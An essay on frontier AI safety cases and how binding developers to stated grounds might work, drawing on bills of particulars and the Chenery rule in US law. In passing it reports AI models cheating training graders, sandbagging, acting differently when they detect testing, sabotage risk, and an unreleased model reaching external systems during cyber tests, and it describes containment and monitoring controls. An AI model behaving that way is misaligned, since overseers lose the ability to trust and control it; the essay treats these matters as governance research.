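# Binding statements of particulars and safety cases for frontier AI

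## What developers claim about a model's safety, and what binding them would mean

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish documents about the dangers of those models and why they consider the dangers acceptable. The most demanding of these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted them. Two papers brought the idea to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might justify deploying an advanced system, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues,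 2024) urges governments to encourage companies to write and share such arguments.

A safety case concludes, roughly, that a model is safe enough to use. The reason may be that the model is too weak to do serious harm, or that it could do harm but a safeguard prevents it. If one reason fails, the developer can switch to another and keep the same conclusion. Courts address a related problem with the bill of particulars, a written statement of the specific grounds of a claim or charge, which limits what a party may prove at trial. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this device for AI. It is an open question whether it would make developers' safety claims easier to check or only easier to break, and the answer depends a good deal on what developers already write.

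### Four kinds of document

A developer writes its safety framework first, before it knows what its next models will be able to do. The framework is a standing policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when the developer's mitigations fall short. They also specify when models are tested, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. The framework's readers are the company's staff, who have to follow it, and outsiders who want to know what the company has committed to.

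Developers' safety policies change. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use. OpenAI says in the framework that the text will keep changing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its rules again by August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

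A system card describes the tests a developer's staff ran on a particular model, the risks they found and the safeguards they put in place. They usually write it for release day, and its readers include customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. It can contain a great deal of evidence, but they need not connect that evidence to a single overall conclusion.

A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risk from its models as a group. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, gives the fullest description of what one should contain. Greenblatt wants the company to compile the evidence that bears on current and near-future catastrophic risk: whether it kept its commitments, what incidents occurred, what its employees think, and where it lacks the evidence to rule out a danger. Under this proposal, the report need not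 state the level of risk, but it should give outsiders enough information to form their own estimate. Third parties without a financial conflict of interest should review the report, including anything the company redacts from the public version.

Unlike all of these, a safety case must state a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer writes it, ideally before the decision it supports, for whoever makes or reviews that decision, whether a company's leadership, an auditor or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments might one day use safety cases to assess whether companies comply with regulation.

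In practice, the terms "safety case" and "risk report" overlap. Anthropic published a 60-page pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic presented it in a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), where he explained why the company had called the document a risk report instead. In other fields, he said, "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience with failure statistics, which AI safety does not yet have.

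### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases for AI are built from claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the rule that links evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support. Large claims break down into smaller ones, so a finished case looks like a tree, with the general conclusion at the top and the test results at the bottom.

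In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an early tree of this kind, a template for a cyber inability argument. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, in this case give real help with serious cyberattacks. Tests of the model's abilities are central to the template. Lee and colleagues explain that modern AI is too opaque for engineers to prove how a model will behave by analysing its design, so they have to observe it.

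The claim in branch C2.2 of the template is "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", and the evidence sits directly beneath it. Feakins and colleagues object that an argument should connect the two. Suppose the evidence is a record of the model failing at a set of hacking tasks. That record could be accurate and still not show "no risk", because the conclusion also assumes that the tasks resemble what a novel attack would take, that the testers drew out the best the model could do, that attackers have no better tools than the testers had, and that the model was not holding back.

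A developer that publishes a safety claim and test results, without explaining why the results support the claim, has not committed itself to any explanation. It can later give whichever one suits it, so others cannot hold it to its reasons.

The inability argument no longer holds for the leading models. By August 2026, eWeek was reporting that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In November 2025, Bowman had already called the argument dubious even for simple forms of sabotage, because unmonitored models can do "a lot of quite scary things".

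Anthropic had first planned to rest its sabotage report on three largely independent arguments: that the model was not smart enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time. None of these arguments, which concerned capability, alignment and control respectively, was sufficient alone. Bowman thought the alignment argument almost worked, but could not exclude rare failures in which an odd context makes a model act out of character. Bowman also thought that no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling control argument. The team ended up defending a few dozen small claims and combining them separately for each route to catastrophe. This makes it hard to bind a developer to a short list of grounds, since a list of the three original arguments would have been easy to read but would have misdescribed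 the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues sort claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types. An assertion-based claim states a property of the system outright, such as "the model does not try to deceive its operators". A constraint-based claim bases safety on a limit on how the system runs, such as "the model works only inside a sandbox with no route to the internet". A capability-based claim concerns what the model can or cannot do. Their general example of a claim, "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", is of this type.

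The categories overlap, as Lee and colleagues expect. A developer that says "this model will not help an amateur write a computer worm" might mean that the model lacks the skill. Testers could refute that by getting the model to write a worm with every safeguard off. Or the developer might mean that a filter blocks the request. The same experiment would not test that claim, so testers would have to attack the filter instead. If the developer has not said which meaning it intends, it can respond to a failure on either test by switching to the other meaning.

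### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Most early work on AI safety cases concerned the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applied them to training. OpenAI said developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. The company acknowledged that it does not yet meet this ideal. It described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

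In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes three technical subjects that the documentation has to cover.

- On alignment training, staff review datasets by machine and by hand and tune the graders that score the model's work. They use AI agents to find and repair training tasks in which a model could win a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is under test and adjusts its behaviour.
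- On containment, several layers of security protect both the sandbox in which the model runs and the research infrastructure beneath it. Red teams, who play the attacker, keep probing for holes. The company stores records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- On monitoring, the company needs systems with high recall, meaning that they catch most instances of the kinds of misbehaviour already known. Urgent alerts carry a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time the training run pauses automatically.

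Under the operational part, someone outside the authoring team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company investigates the root cause, tells affected third parties as soon as it can, and publishes its findings when the investigation ends. According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting all this into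 practice internally and expected to revise it within weeks.

Parts of this come close to a binding statement. The rule that new facts can invalidate the case, and that the run must then stop, only works if the case rests on identifiable grounds. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether a ground has failed. The guidelines also do not address whether a team whose containment argument has failed may return a week later with a monitoring argument for the same run. Perhaps this should be allowed if the new argument is good.

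Seven weeks later, OpenAI described its wider practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the emphasis is on containing models in sandboxes. It shifts to alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and to protection against misuse and misalignment at scale when the model is released publicly. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The grounds for calling the same model safe therefore change between stages, for good reasons, and any statement that binds a developer to its grounds would have to name the stage it covers.

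### Objections to safety cases, and the replies

Greenblatt thinks writing a safety case puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind, because their task is to argue that the model is safe. The problem is worse, in his view, because the company would very likely carry on even without a good case and wants to look as good as possible. He does not expect companies to produce cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. So he would have them collect the best evidence on both sides in a risk report. He also considers current safety policies "extremely weak and vague", so outsiders would learn little even from a finding of full compliance.

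Greenblatt acknowledges the opposing argument, which holds that the burden of proof should lie with developers and that evidence will be sparse, not least because companies can choose not to look for it. The headline would then make a large political difference, because saying that a company cannot argue for safety sounds like a reason to pause, while saying that nobody has compelling evidence of risk sounds like permission to proceed. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but predicts that developers will write bad safety cases, critics will point out the flaws, and nobody will be moved to strong action. He would still accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticize it in detail.

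Some readers were not persuaded. One doubted that changing the label would change what authors include. Another, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, said the situation would be different if someone actually evaluated the safety cases and restricted research when safety was questionable.

There is little evidence either way on the psychological claim. Bowman's account of the pilot report offers some, and it points mildly against Greenblatt. The people writing it were arguing that the risk was very low, the framing Greenblatt distrusts, and while doing so they found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the routes to catastrophe. METR and an internal team with access to the same information each wrote a critique, and both disputed details but accepted the conclusion. However, this is one exercise, and the account comes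 from inside the company that ran it.

Greenblatt's argument gives one reason to make statements binding and one reason not to. If vagueness makes compliance meaningless, a binding statement would help by forcing developers to be specific. But it would also attach consequences to each sentence, which would probably increase the pressure to look good that may already distort what developers write.

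Westover (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* to one use of safety cases, not to safety cases in general. Under the scheme Westover criticizes, a company that wants to deploy a model has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control, and has to halt development if they remain unconvinced. One of Westover's two main objections is that dangerous deployments are only part of the danger. Thieves could steal the algorithms of a company that never deploys anything harmful, and a plan to stop just before the point of danger assumes that stopping will work as quickly as hoped.

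The other objection, which bears more closely on binding, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors will therefore rely on judgements without settled principles, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to keep taking the same risks, "but now with a stamp of approval". Loose standards also leave room for favouritism between companies. The proposed alternative is a blunt stopgap, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research or a cap on the computing power they use for that research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

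OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the first objection, because they apply to training and cover the security of the research infrastructure. The second is harder to answer. With a list of specific claims, auditors could check whether each one held without having to judge the model's safety as a whole. That should leave less room for arbitrary judgement, but it doesn't establish that a model is safe if all the claims are true. A developer could satisfy every item in a binding statement and still release a dangerous model, and the auditors' approval would then be more misleading because it was so precise.

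Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, want better safety cases rather than fewer. They warn of "paper safety", safety engineering's term for a case compiled to confirm a decision already made. They argue that AI developers risk this because they build the justification at the end of development. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. On this view, developers should start a safety case when development begins and keep updating it until the system goes out of service.

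They also answer Greenblatt this way. The purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk, so his criticism applies to the AI versions he has seen but not to the original practice. This answer is fair, but it does not address his point about incentives, which would affect a safety case whether developers started it early or late.

The same paper raises an objection that any proposal for binding statements has to address. Clymer and colleagues had suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards over time. Feakins and colleagues reject this because hard standards are rigid and static, while a safety case has to change with the system it describes. British practice developed under regulation that sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. Feakins and colleagues also dislike splitting a case into separate parts for separate phases, because the method's strength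 lies in examining the system as a whole. A short list of binding claims seems open to both objections, since it would fix the text and take a few sentences out of a connected argument.

Freezing developers' statements is a bigger problem in AI than in other fields because statements about AI models go out of date quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand, that its behaviour shifts with prompts and fine-tuning, and that a business using someone else's model may find it changed without notice. One partial remedy is to let developers change the text as long as everyone can see the change. Lee and colleagues sketch a registry that would keep validated versions of each safety case so that overseers could trace changes. The registry would not stop a developer from abandoning one of its grounds for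 a safety claim, but outsiders would know when it had done so.

### The proposal, and three senses of "binding"

A hypothetical statement of particulars would be a short list of the specific safety claims a developer relies on for one model at one stage, with the grounds for each. Under an accompanying rule of confinement, the developer could not rely on unstated grounds in any later proceeding, whether a regulator's review, an audit, an enforcement action or a lawsuit. It could amend the list only through a recorded change. A difference between what the developer stated and what is proved in the proceeding would be a variance, and the rules would have to define which variances matter.

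Suppose the only ground a developer lists is that its model cannot write working exploits for widely used software. Six months later, outside testers get the model to write one. The developer answers that its filters would have stopped any customer from doing the same, which may well be true. Under confinement, the developer cannot rely on the filters unless it listed them or amended the statement before the challenge, so it loses the point in that proceeding. The main drawback of the rule is that a developer can lose in this way even if its model is safe.

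"Binding" also has other meanings, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. For example, the developer might have written that a filter screens every request to its public service.

Confinement limits what the developer may argue. If the filter fails, the developer cannot rely on a customer-vetting system that it never mentioned. The developer may still switch the filter off, but it would then have no argument left that the model is safe.

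A duty to act as described governs what the developer does. A developer that has said it uses a filter must keep the filter running. Switching it off breaches the duty, even if no harm follows and even if the developer has installed something better.

A penalty for false statements applies only if the statement was false when the developer wrote it, and often only if the developer knew or should have known it was false. A developer could therefore describe a filter accurately, remove it the following week, and face no penalty.

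A law can impose any of these without the others, and each gives a company's lawyers a different reason for caution. Penalties for false statements encourage vague wording, and a duty to act encourages developers to promise little. Confinement instead encourages them to list every ground they can think of, so that none is missing when they need it, but a statement of fifty grounds would confine nobody. The objection that safety cases must be free to change is strong against a duty to act, but weaker against confinement if developers can openly amend their statements.

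Confinement also does nothing about risks that a developer never mentions, because the developer has stated no ground that could fail. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, proposes a section that would help, headed "Risks Not Considered". The company would use it to explain why it left out each risk that it or another major developer has recognised elsewhere.

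### Two tests for a stated claim

A claim is checkable when an outsider can tell what observation would show it to be false and can make that observation. Developers often publish specific claims that meet only the first condition, because they concern things only the developers' own staff can see.

A statement is brittle when it fails, or forbids sensible action, because of an error or a change that does not affect safety. For example, a statement that names version 3 of a filter is brittle if installing a better version 4 counts as a breach.

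Four statements that have already come up, or that OpenAI has made about its own practice, show how the tests apply.

| Statement | What would show it false | Who could look | Harmless event that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system poses no risk of novel cyberattack (AISI template) | One new kind of attack carried out with its help | Anyone who learns of the attack, though attackers seldom advertise their tools | A trivial attack that happens to be new |
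| A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order (OpenAI, November 2026) | A timed drill that overruns | Staff, or an auditor inside the company | A drill that takes 36 seconds |
| Frontier training runs with no live internet access (OpenAI, November 2026) | A connection in the network logs | Staff, or an auditor with the logs | A brief, supervised connection to fetch a security fix |
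| Monitors have high recall for known misbehaviour (OpenAI, September 2026) | Unclear, because "high" has no number | Nobody, until the developer gives a figure | Hardly anything |

Making a claim more precise tends to make it easier to check but also easier to violate, which is why the monitoring statement does well in the last column and poorly in the others. A developer could reduce this trade-off by writing a precise claim that allows for some failures. For example, it could state that a halt order stops all output within 60 seconds in at least 99 of every 100 drills, and that an outside auditor runs the drills and keeps the timings. One slow drill would not violate that claim, and an outsider would know exactly what to check. Someone would still have to show that 60 seconds is fast enough to prevent the harm in question, because a claim can be easy to check and hard to violate without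 establishing that.

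## How courts hold a party to the grounds it has stated

American courts have been weighing precision against brittleness for well over a century, often in very small criminal cases. An indictment, the formal accusation of a serious crime, can be legally valid and still tell the accused very little. A salesman accused only of embezzling from his employer some time in the spring cannot look for receipts or witnesses until he knows which payments the prosecutor means. A bill of particulars supplies the missing detail. The defendant asks which payments, the prosecutor answers in writing, and the judge holds the prosecutor to that answer at trial.

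### From a general charge to a written answer

Section 200.95 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law, *Indictment; bill of particulars* (New York State Senate, 2020), requires the prosecutor to state facts that the indictment leaves out. These include the substance of what the prosecution intends to prove each defendant did, and whether it will try to show that the defendant committed the crime personally, helped someone else commit it, or both.

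The defendant starts the process with a written request, normally within thirty days of arraignment, the hearing at which a court formally presents the charge. The request must list the facts wanted and assert that the defence cannot prepare properly without them. The prosecutor then has fifteen days, or as soon afterwards as is practicable, to serve the bill or refuse in writing with reasons. The prosecutor may refuse if the request is late, if the defence does not need the information, or if an answer would, for example, expose an informant. The defendant can take a refusal to a judge, who must order an answer on any item that is proper and that the defence needs. The case then stops until the prosecutor files the bill.

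A bill need not contain evidence. The prosecutor may have to state that the defendant sold a stolen car to a particular buyer on 3 May, but not that the buyer will testify or that a camera recorded the sale.

Before trial, a New York prosecutor can amend the bill of particulars without anyone's permission by serving and filing a new version. Once the trial has begun, the judge must allow an amendment if the prosecutor acted in good faith and the change will not unduly prejudice the defendant. The defendant can ask for an adjournment to deal with the change. The bill therefore binds the prosecutor only loosely before trial, though each change goes on record, and more tightly during trial, when the defence can no longer easily adapt.

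Three sentences in *Rule 7* of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure govern bills of particulars in federal courts. The court "may" direct the government to file a bill, and the defendant may ask for one before arraignment, within fourteen days after it, or later if the court permits. The government may amend the bill "subject to such conditions as justice requires". A federal defendant therefore depends on the judge's discretion both to obtain a bill and to limit changes to it.

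Sections 3041 to 3044 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules let either side of a private lawsuit demand a bill of particulars from the other. The recipient has thirty days to provide the bill or object, and may amend the bill once without permission before the case goes on the trial calendar. If a party wilfully withholds particulars that it should have given, the judge can bar it from offering evidence on the point. In a personal injury case, the defendant can ask for details such as the date and place of the accident, a general statement of the negligent acts, the injuries, and the money lost. The plaintiff in a negligence case must swear to the bill.

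These civil rules also let an injured plaintiff update the figures for continuing disability and expense without asking the court, up to thirty days before trial, but the update cannot claim a new injury. For example, a plaintiff whose back is still injured a year later can add that year's medical bills, but not a knee injury.

Most American states abolished the bill of particulars in the 1940s and 1950s. By then lawyers could get much of the same information through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony before trial. This matters for any attempt to borrow the bill, because it is most useful to someone who cannot otherwise find out what the opponent will rely on.

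### Six customers and three drinks

The example of the salesman facing an unexplained embezzlement charge resembles a real case. In the spring of 1926, Wadford worked a truck route in North Carolina for M. L. Shealey, selling oil and gasoline and collecting the money. The state charged him with keeping some of it. At his request, the solicitor, as North Carolina called its prosecutors, supplied a bill of particulars naming six customers whose payments he allegedly took. At trial, the judge let the state present evidence about two more customers over Wadford's objection, and Wadford was found guilty.

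In *State v. Wadford* (1927), the North Carolina Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The court had remarked in earlier cases that a bill of particulars confines the state to the items listed, but it had never had to decide the point. It now found that courts elsewhere agreed. A trial judge may choose whether to order a bill, but once the prosecutor has furnished one, it gives the defendant notice of the events the trial will cover and limits the evidence to those events.

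The court's main reason was that a bill without this limit could leave a defendant worse off than no bill. Someone who has prepared to answer for six customers may be off guard when the prosecutor brings up a seventh. Quoting an Illinois case, the judges called such a bill "a snare and a delusion". They also held that the effect of the bill prevailed over the principle that often lets prosecutors introduce similar acts to show what a defendant knew or intended. The two extra accounts might otherwise have been admitted on that basis.

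The solicitor could have avoided the problem by asking permission to amend the list from six customers to eight, since North Carolina allowed amendment at any time on fair terms. But a bill of particulars was not part of the indictment, so the state could not use it to charge a different crime or to fix a fundamental defect in the indictment.

In *State v. Ryan* (1913), Louisiana accused Ryan of keeping a "grog and tippling shop" without a licence on 24 August 1912. The district attorney stated in the particulars that Ryan had sold two drinks of whisky and a bottle of beer that day at his place of business in Lake Charles. At trial the state offered proof of those sales, then tried to prove others on 21 August. Ryan objected that the earlier sales were in neither the indictment nor the particulars and that they took him by surprise. The Supreme Court of Louisiana agreed, set aside the conviction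 and sent the case back for another trial.

The court excluded evidence of the sales on 21 August for lack of notice, and did not suggest that it was false or unreliable. The sales did not contradict the particulars. If anything, they would have supported the charge, because a man looks more like the keeper of a shop if he sells whisky on two days rather than one.

Ryan had already been convicted once and had won a new trial. The judge at the second trial said that there was no written bill, only an oral statement that the state would rely on certain sales and "other sales". The Supreme Court supposed that he thought the written bill had expired with the first trial. It found the bill still in the record, with nothing to show that anyone had set it aside, and enforced it. A party that no longer wants to be bound by its stated particulars has to withdraw or amend them, and cannot assume that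 they lapse when a new round begins.

A prosecutor can even take on this obligation by accident. In *Stevens v. United States* (1953), the government accused the defendants of making false statements about costs, and the indictment described exactly what made them false. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove the statements false in the way they had described, just as if a judge had ordered a bill of particulars. This is fair to the defendant, but it gives prosecutors a reason to leave such detail out of future indictments unless someone demands it. A developer's lawyers could decide to leave detail out of a system card for the same reason.

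### When a mismatch does not matter

Wadford won a new trial without having to show that the two extra accounts had changed the verdict. Later federal courts were less generous to defendants who complained of a variance between the particulars and the proof. The judges in *United States v. Nicholas Crowder* (1965) wrote that federal criminal procedure had "evolved far from the formalism" that might once have made a variance fatal.

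*United States v. Glaze* shows how far a prosecutor can depart from its stated particulars without penalty under the newer approach. The government charged Solon Glaze with narcotics offences on three dates, in standard wording that covered receiving, concealing and selling a drug. It refused to tell him before trial whether it was alleging a sale. Judge Levet ordered it to name everyone it alleged had acted with Glaze or in connection with him. The government named only Robinson, a federal narcotics agent. At trial, Robinson testified that he had bought narcotics in Glaze's apartment through an informer, Saul Scott, who had been in the room. Glaze's lawyer asked the judge to strike the testimony. The judge, sitting without a jury, declined and convicted Glaze on two counts.

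In *United States of America v. Solon Glaze* (1963), the Second Circuit held that the government should have named Scott, but it upheld the conviction because a variance justifies reversal only if it has prejudiced the defendant. Glaze said that he had suspected Scott and that his lawyer had stopped investigating Scott after seeing the bill. The judges were not persuaded that this had done much harm. The bill had given the date, hour and place of each transaction and the agent's name. Glaze had known Scott for seven years and had met him within about a month of the trial, and Scott's part in the sales came out in the first minutes of the trial.

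They also thought Glaze had asked for the wrong remedy. Striking Robinson's testimony would in effect have acquitted Glaze, whereas an adjournment would have given his lawyer time to find Scott and resume the investigation.

The judges criticised the government's conduct as "more in the spirit of a ride to hounds" than a fair search for the truth, but the government kept its conviction even though it had failed to comply with an order to provide names. The prejudice rule prevents a harmless error from deciding a case. But it also requires the party that received the bad information to show harm, which gives a prosecutor who knows the rule less reason to be careful.

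The rule works better for plain mistakes, because it would be hard to defend freeing a guilty defendant over one. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1968), a prosecution over a stolen vehicle, the government's bill gave the wrong licence-plate number. After the government had presented its case, the trial judge let it correct the bill to match the evidence. The appeals court found no abuse of discretion and no prejudice.

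Some judges preferred to order fewer bills of particulars so that proper evidence would not be excluded. In *United States v. Gouled* (1918), Felix Gouled asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York for particulars of a federal charge. Judge Hutcheson accepted the strict view that anyone who furnishes a bill "must be confined to the particulars he has specified". He therefore warned that a court should never grant a bill if it would shut out proper evidence that the government does not yet know about. A criminal trial, he wrote, is "not a play of thrust and parry", and judges should make only those demands that help to bring out the facts.

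Hutcheson's worry was reasonable, because the more tightly a statement binds, the riskier it is to make one before the evidence is in. New York lets the prosecutor amend freely before trial. This seems better than Hutcheson's answer, because the defendant gets the information and the prosecutor can still act on a late discovery. It depends on there being a date after which changes become difficult.

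### The same ground, or a new one

Holding a party to its stated grounds also requires someone to decide whether it has really changed them. This question arose in the Bronx, where prosecutors accused Abu Kabir and a pharmacy company of stealing from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by billing for prescription refills. Kabir's lawyer asked whether the alleged fraud was that the pharmacy had never handed over the medicine or that the doctors had never authorised the refills. The prosecutors answered in writing that the doctors had not authorised them.

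The defence lawyers then went through the billing records and the prescriptions and argued that doctors had authorised many of the refills. The prosecutors checked and partly agreed, but while checking they also concluded that some of the original prescriptions were forgeries. They announced that they would prove at trial that Kabir had forged them. The defence objected that this was a different theory of the crime.

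Judge Newman of the Supreme Court, Bronx County, disagreed in *People v Kabir* (2006). She held that forgery was a new way of proving the same theory, because on either version the doctor named on the prescription had not authorised the refill. New York prosecutors may not offer proof that contradicts their particulars, and evidence that customers never received their medicine might have contradicted them. The judge had already cancelled the trial date so that the defence could study the new material.

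The decision is defensible, since the defence had notice and time. But it shows that a statement confines its maker less the more generally the maker is allowed to write it. Part of the prosecutors' factual case failed when the defence examined it, and they replaced it with different facts leading to the same conclusion. They could do so because "not authorised" was broad enough to cover both. Similarly, a developer might write that "safeguards prevent customers from obtaining working exploits". If testers defeated the filter, the developer could point to its vetting of customers and say it was still relying on safeguards. It would have a good argument under the reasoning in *Kabir*.

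### Agencies and the reasons they gave

A developer's position is closer to that of a government agency, which often has to defend its own decisions, than to that of a prosecutor, who attacks someone else's conduct. American courts hold agencies to their stated reasons under a separate rule, which comes from a dispute over the shares of a utility company.

In 1937, the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, began a reorganisation that needed the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered successive plans, the officers and directors who controlled the company bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. They admitted that they were buying to protect their interests. Under the final plan, those shares would have become more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, and accepted that the purchases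 showed "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price". But it ruled that managers in their position had a duty not to trade, and made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC said that its order applied principles courts had already laid down. Justice Frankfurter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion that courts had laid down no such principles. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing of a reorganisation and much else about it. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC could develop stricter standards than the courts had, but it had not done so in the order under review, and an order must be judged on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action ...". The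 Court sent the case back to the SEC.

This rule is stricter than the one judges apply to one another. An appeals court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since it would be wasteful to send the case back for the same answer. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Frankfurter explained that agencies were treated differently because Congress had given certain policy judgements to the agency alone. If the agency has not made the judgement, a court cannot make it for the agency, just as it cannot find a fact that only a jury may find. The Court added that it did not require a particular form of words, or reasons set out with "artistic refinement".

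The SEC reconsidered and imposed the same terms, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations. The managers challenged the order again. In 1947, the Supreme Court noted that the agency had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and upheld the order. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had earlier refused to enforce.

So the managers' win in 1943 gained them only four years. But the rule did make the commissioners themselves adopt the new reasons in a decision that others could challenge, when their lawyers would have been content to supply those reasons in court.

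The Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger matter in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017, the department had decided to end DACA, a programme that shielded many people who had come to the United States as children from deportation and allowed them to work. Its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. The next year a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, chose to defend that decision with additional policy reasons rather than make a new decision. The Court refused to consider policy reasons that had played no part in the original decision, and said the department would have to make a new decision if it wanted to rely on them.

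The department's decision failed on the reasons it originally gave. *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2019) quotes the key passage, in which the Court faulted the department for not considering whether to keep the protection from deportation or what to do about the hardship to people in the programme. The Court sent the case back so that the department could "consider the problem anew".

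An agency may therefore change its reasons, but it has to do so openly and take responsibility for a new decision. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could replace a failed argument about containment with one about monitoring, but only if the people who had approved the model approved it again on the new ground. The developer's lawyers could not introduce the new argument on their own at the hearing.

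### What happens after a case goes back

Critics of the Chenery rule usually complain that it wastes time. If the agency can reach the same result with better reasons, sending the case back (a remand) may produce only delay and a longer document. Some Ninth Circuit judges compared repeated remands in asylum cases to Zeno's paradox, in which the arrow never reaches its target. Walker found in an earlier study that appeals courts refused to remand in roughly one in five immigration cases where the rule called for it, and in about one in three in the Fifth and Ninth Circuits.

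Whether the complaint is right depends on what agencies do after a court rules against them. Schuck and Elliott (1990) observed in *To the Chevron Station* that writers on administrative law tend to assume that such a ruling controls the agency's later behaviour in the case. Walker and Saywell examined this assumption for immigration, using a freedom of information request to obtain the decisions that immigration authorities made after appeals courts sent cases back to them.

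About 20 per cent of the immigrants were denied relief the second time. Half prevailed on an issue that the court had sent back, and the remaining outcomes were harder to classify as wins or losses. In 16 per cent of cases overall, the authorities ended or shelved the proceedings. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the agency's own appeals body, discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80 per cent of its decisions, and at length in nearly a quarter. The agency therefore seems to do more than reword its earlier decisions.

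There are reasons for caution. These immigrants had already persuaded a federal appeals court that something had gone wrong, and 92 per cent of them had lawyers, far more than in immigration cases generally. The process took 2.2 years on average (median 1.6), and an immigrant who would have won if the judges had decided the case gained nothing from the wait. One asylum case that the Supreme Court sent back in 2009 spent more than eleven years with the agency before it returned to an appeals court.

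Walker and Saywell defend the practice mainly for its effect on other cases. Federal courts review less than 2 per cent of immigration decisions, so correcting them one at a time does little for people whose cases are never reviewed. An agency that has to redo careless work has a reason to do it properly the first time, and may also change its training and guidance. Officials at a dozen agencies said in interviews that they pay close attention to remands, though they would probably say so regardless. Courts can also set a deadline, ask to be told the outcome, or keep the case so that it returns to the same judges.

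Deadlines seem to matter a lot. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes two very different responses from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. The EPA reissued the rule early the next year from its existing record, which included plenty of cost data. In another case, an appeals court sent back air-pollution regulations but left them in force and set no deadline, and the EPA took fifteen years to reissue them. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that, without a specific and enforceable order, an agency has almost as much freedom after losing as it had before.

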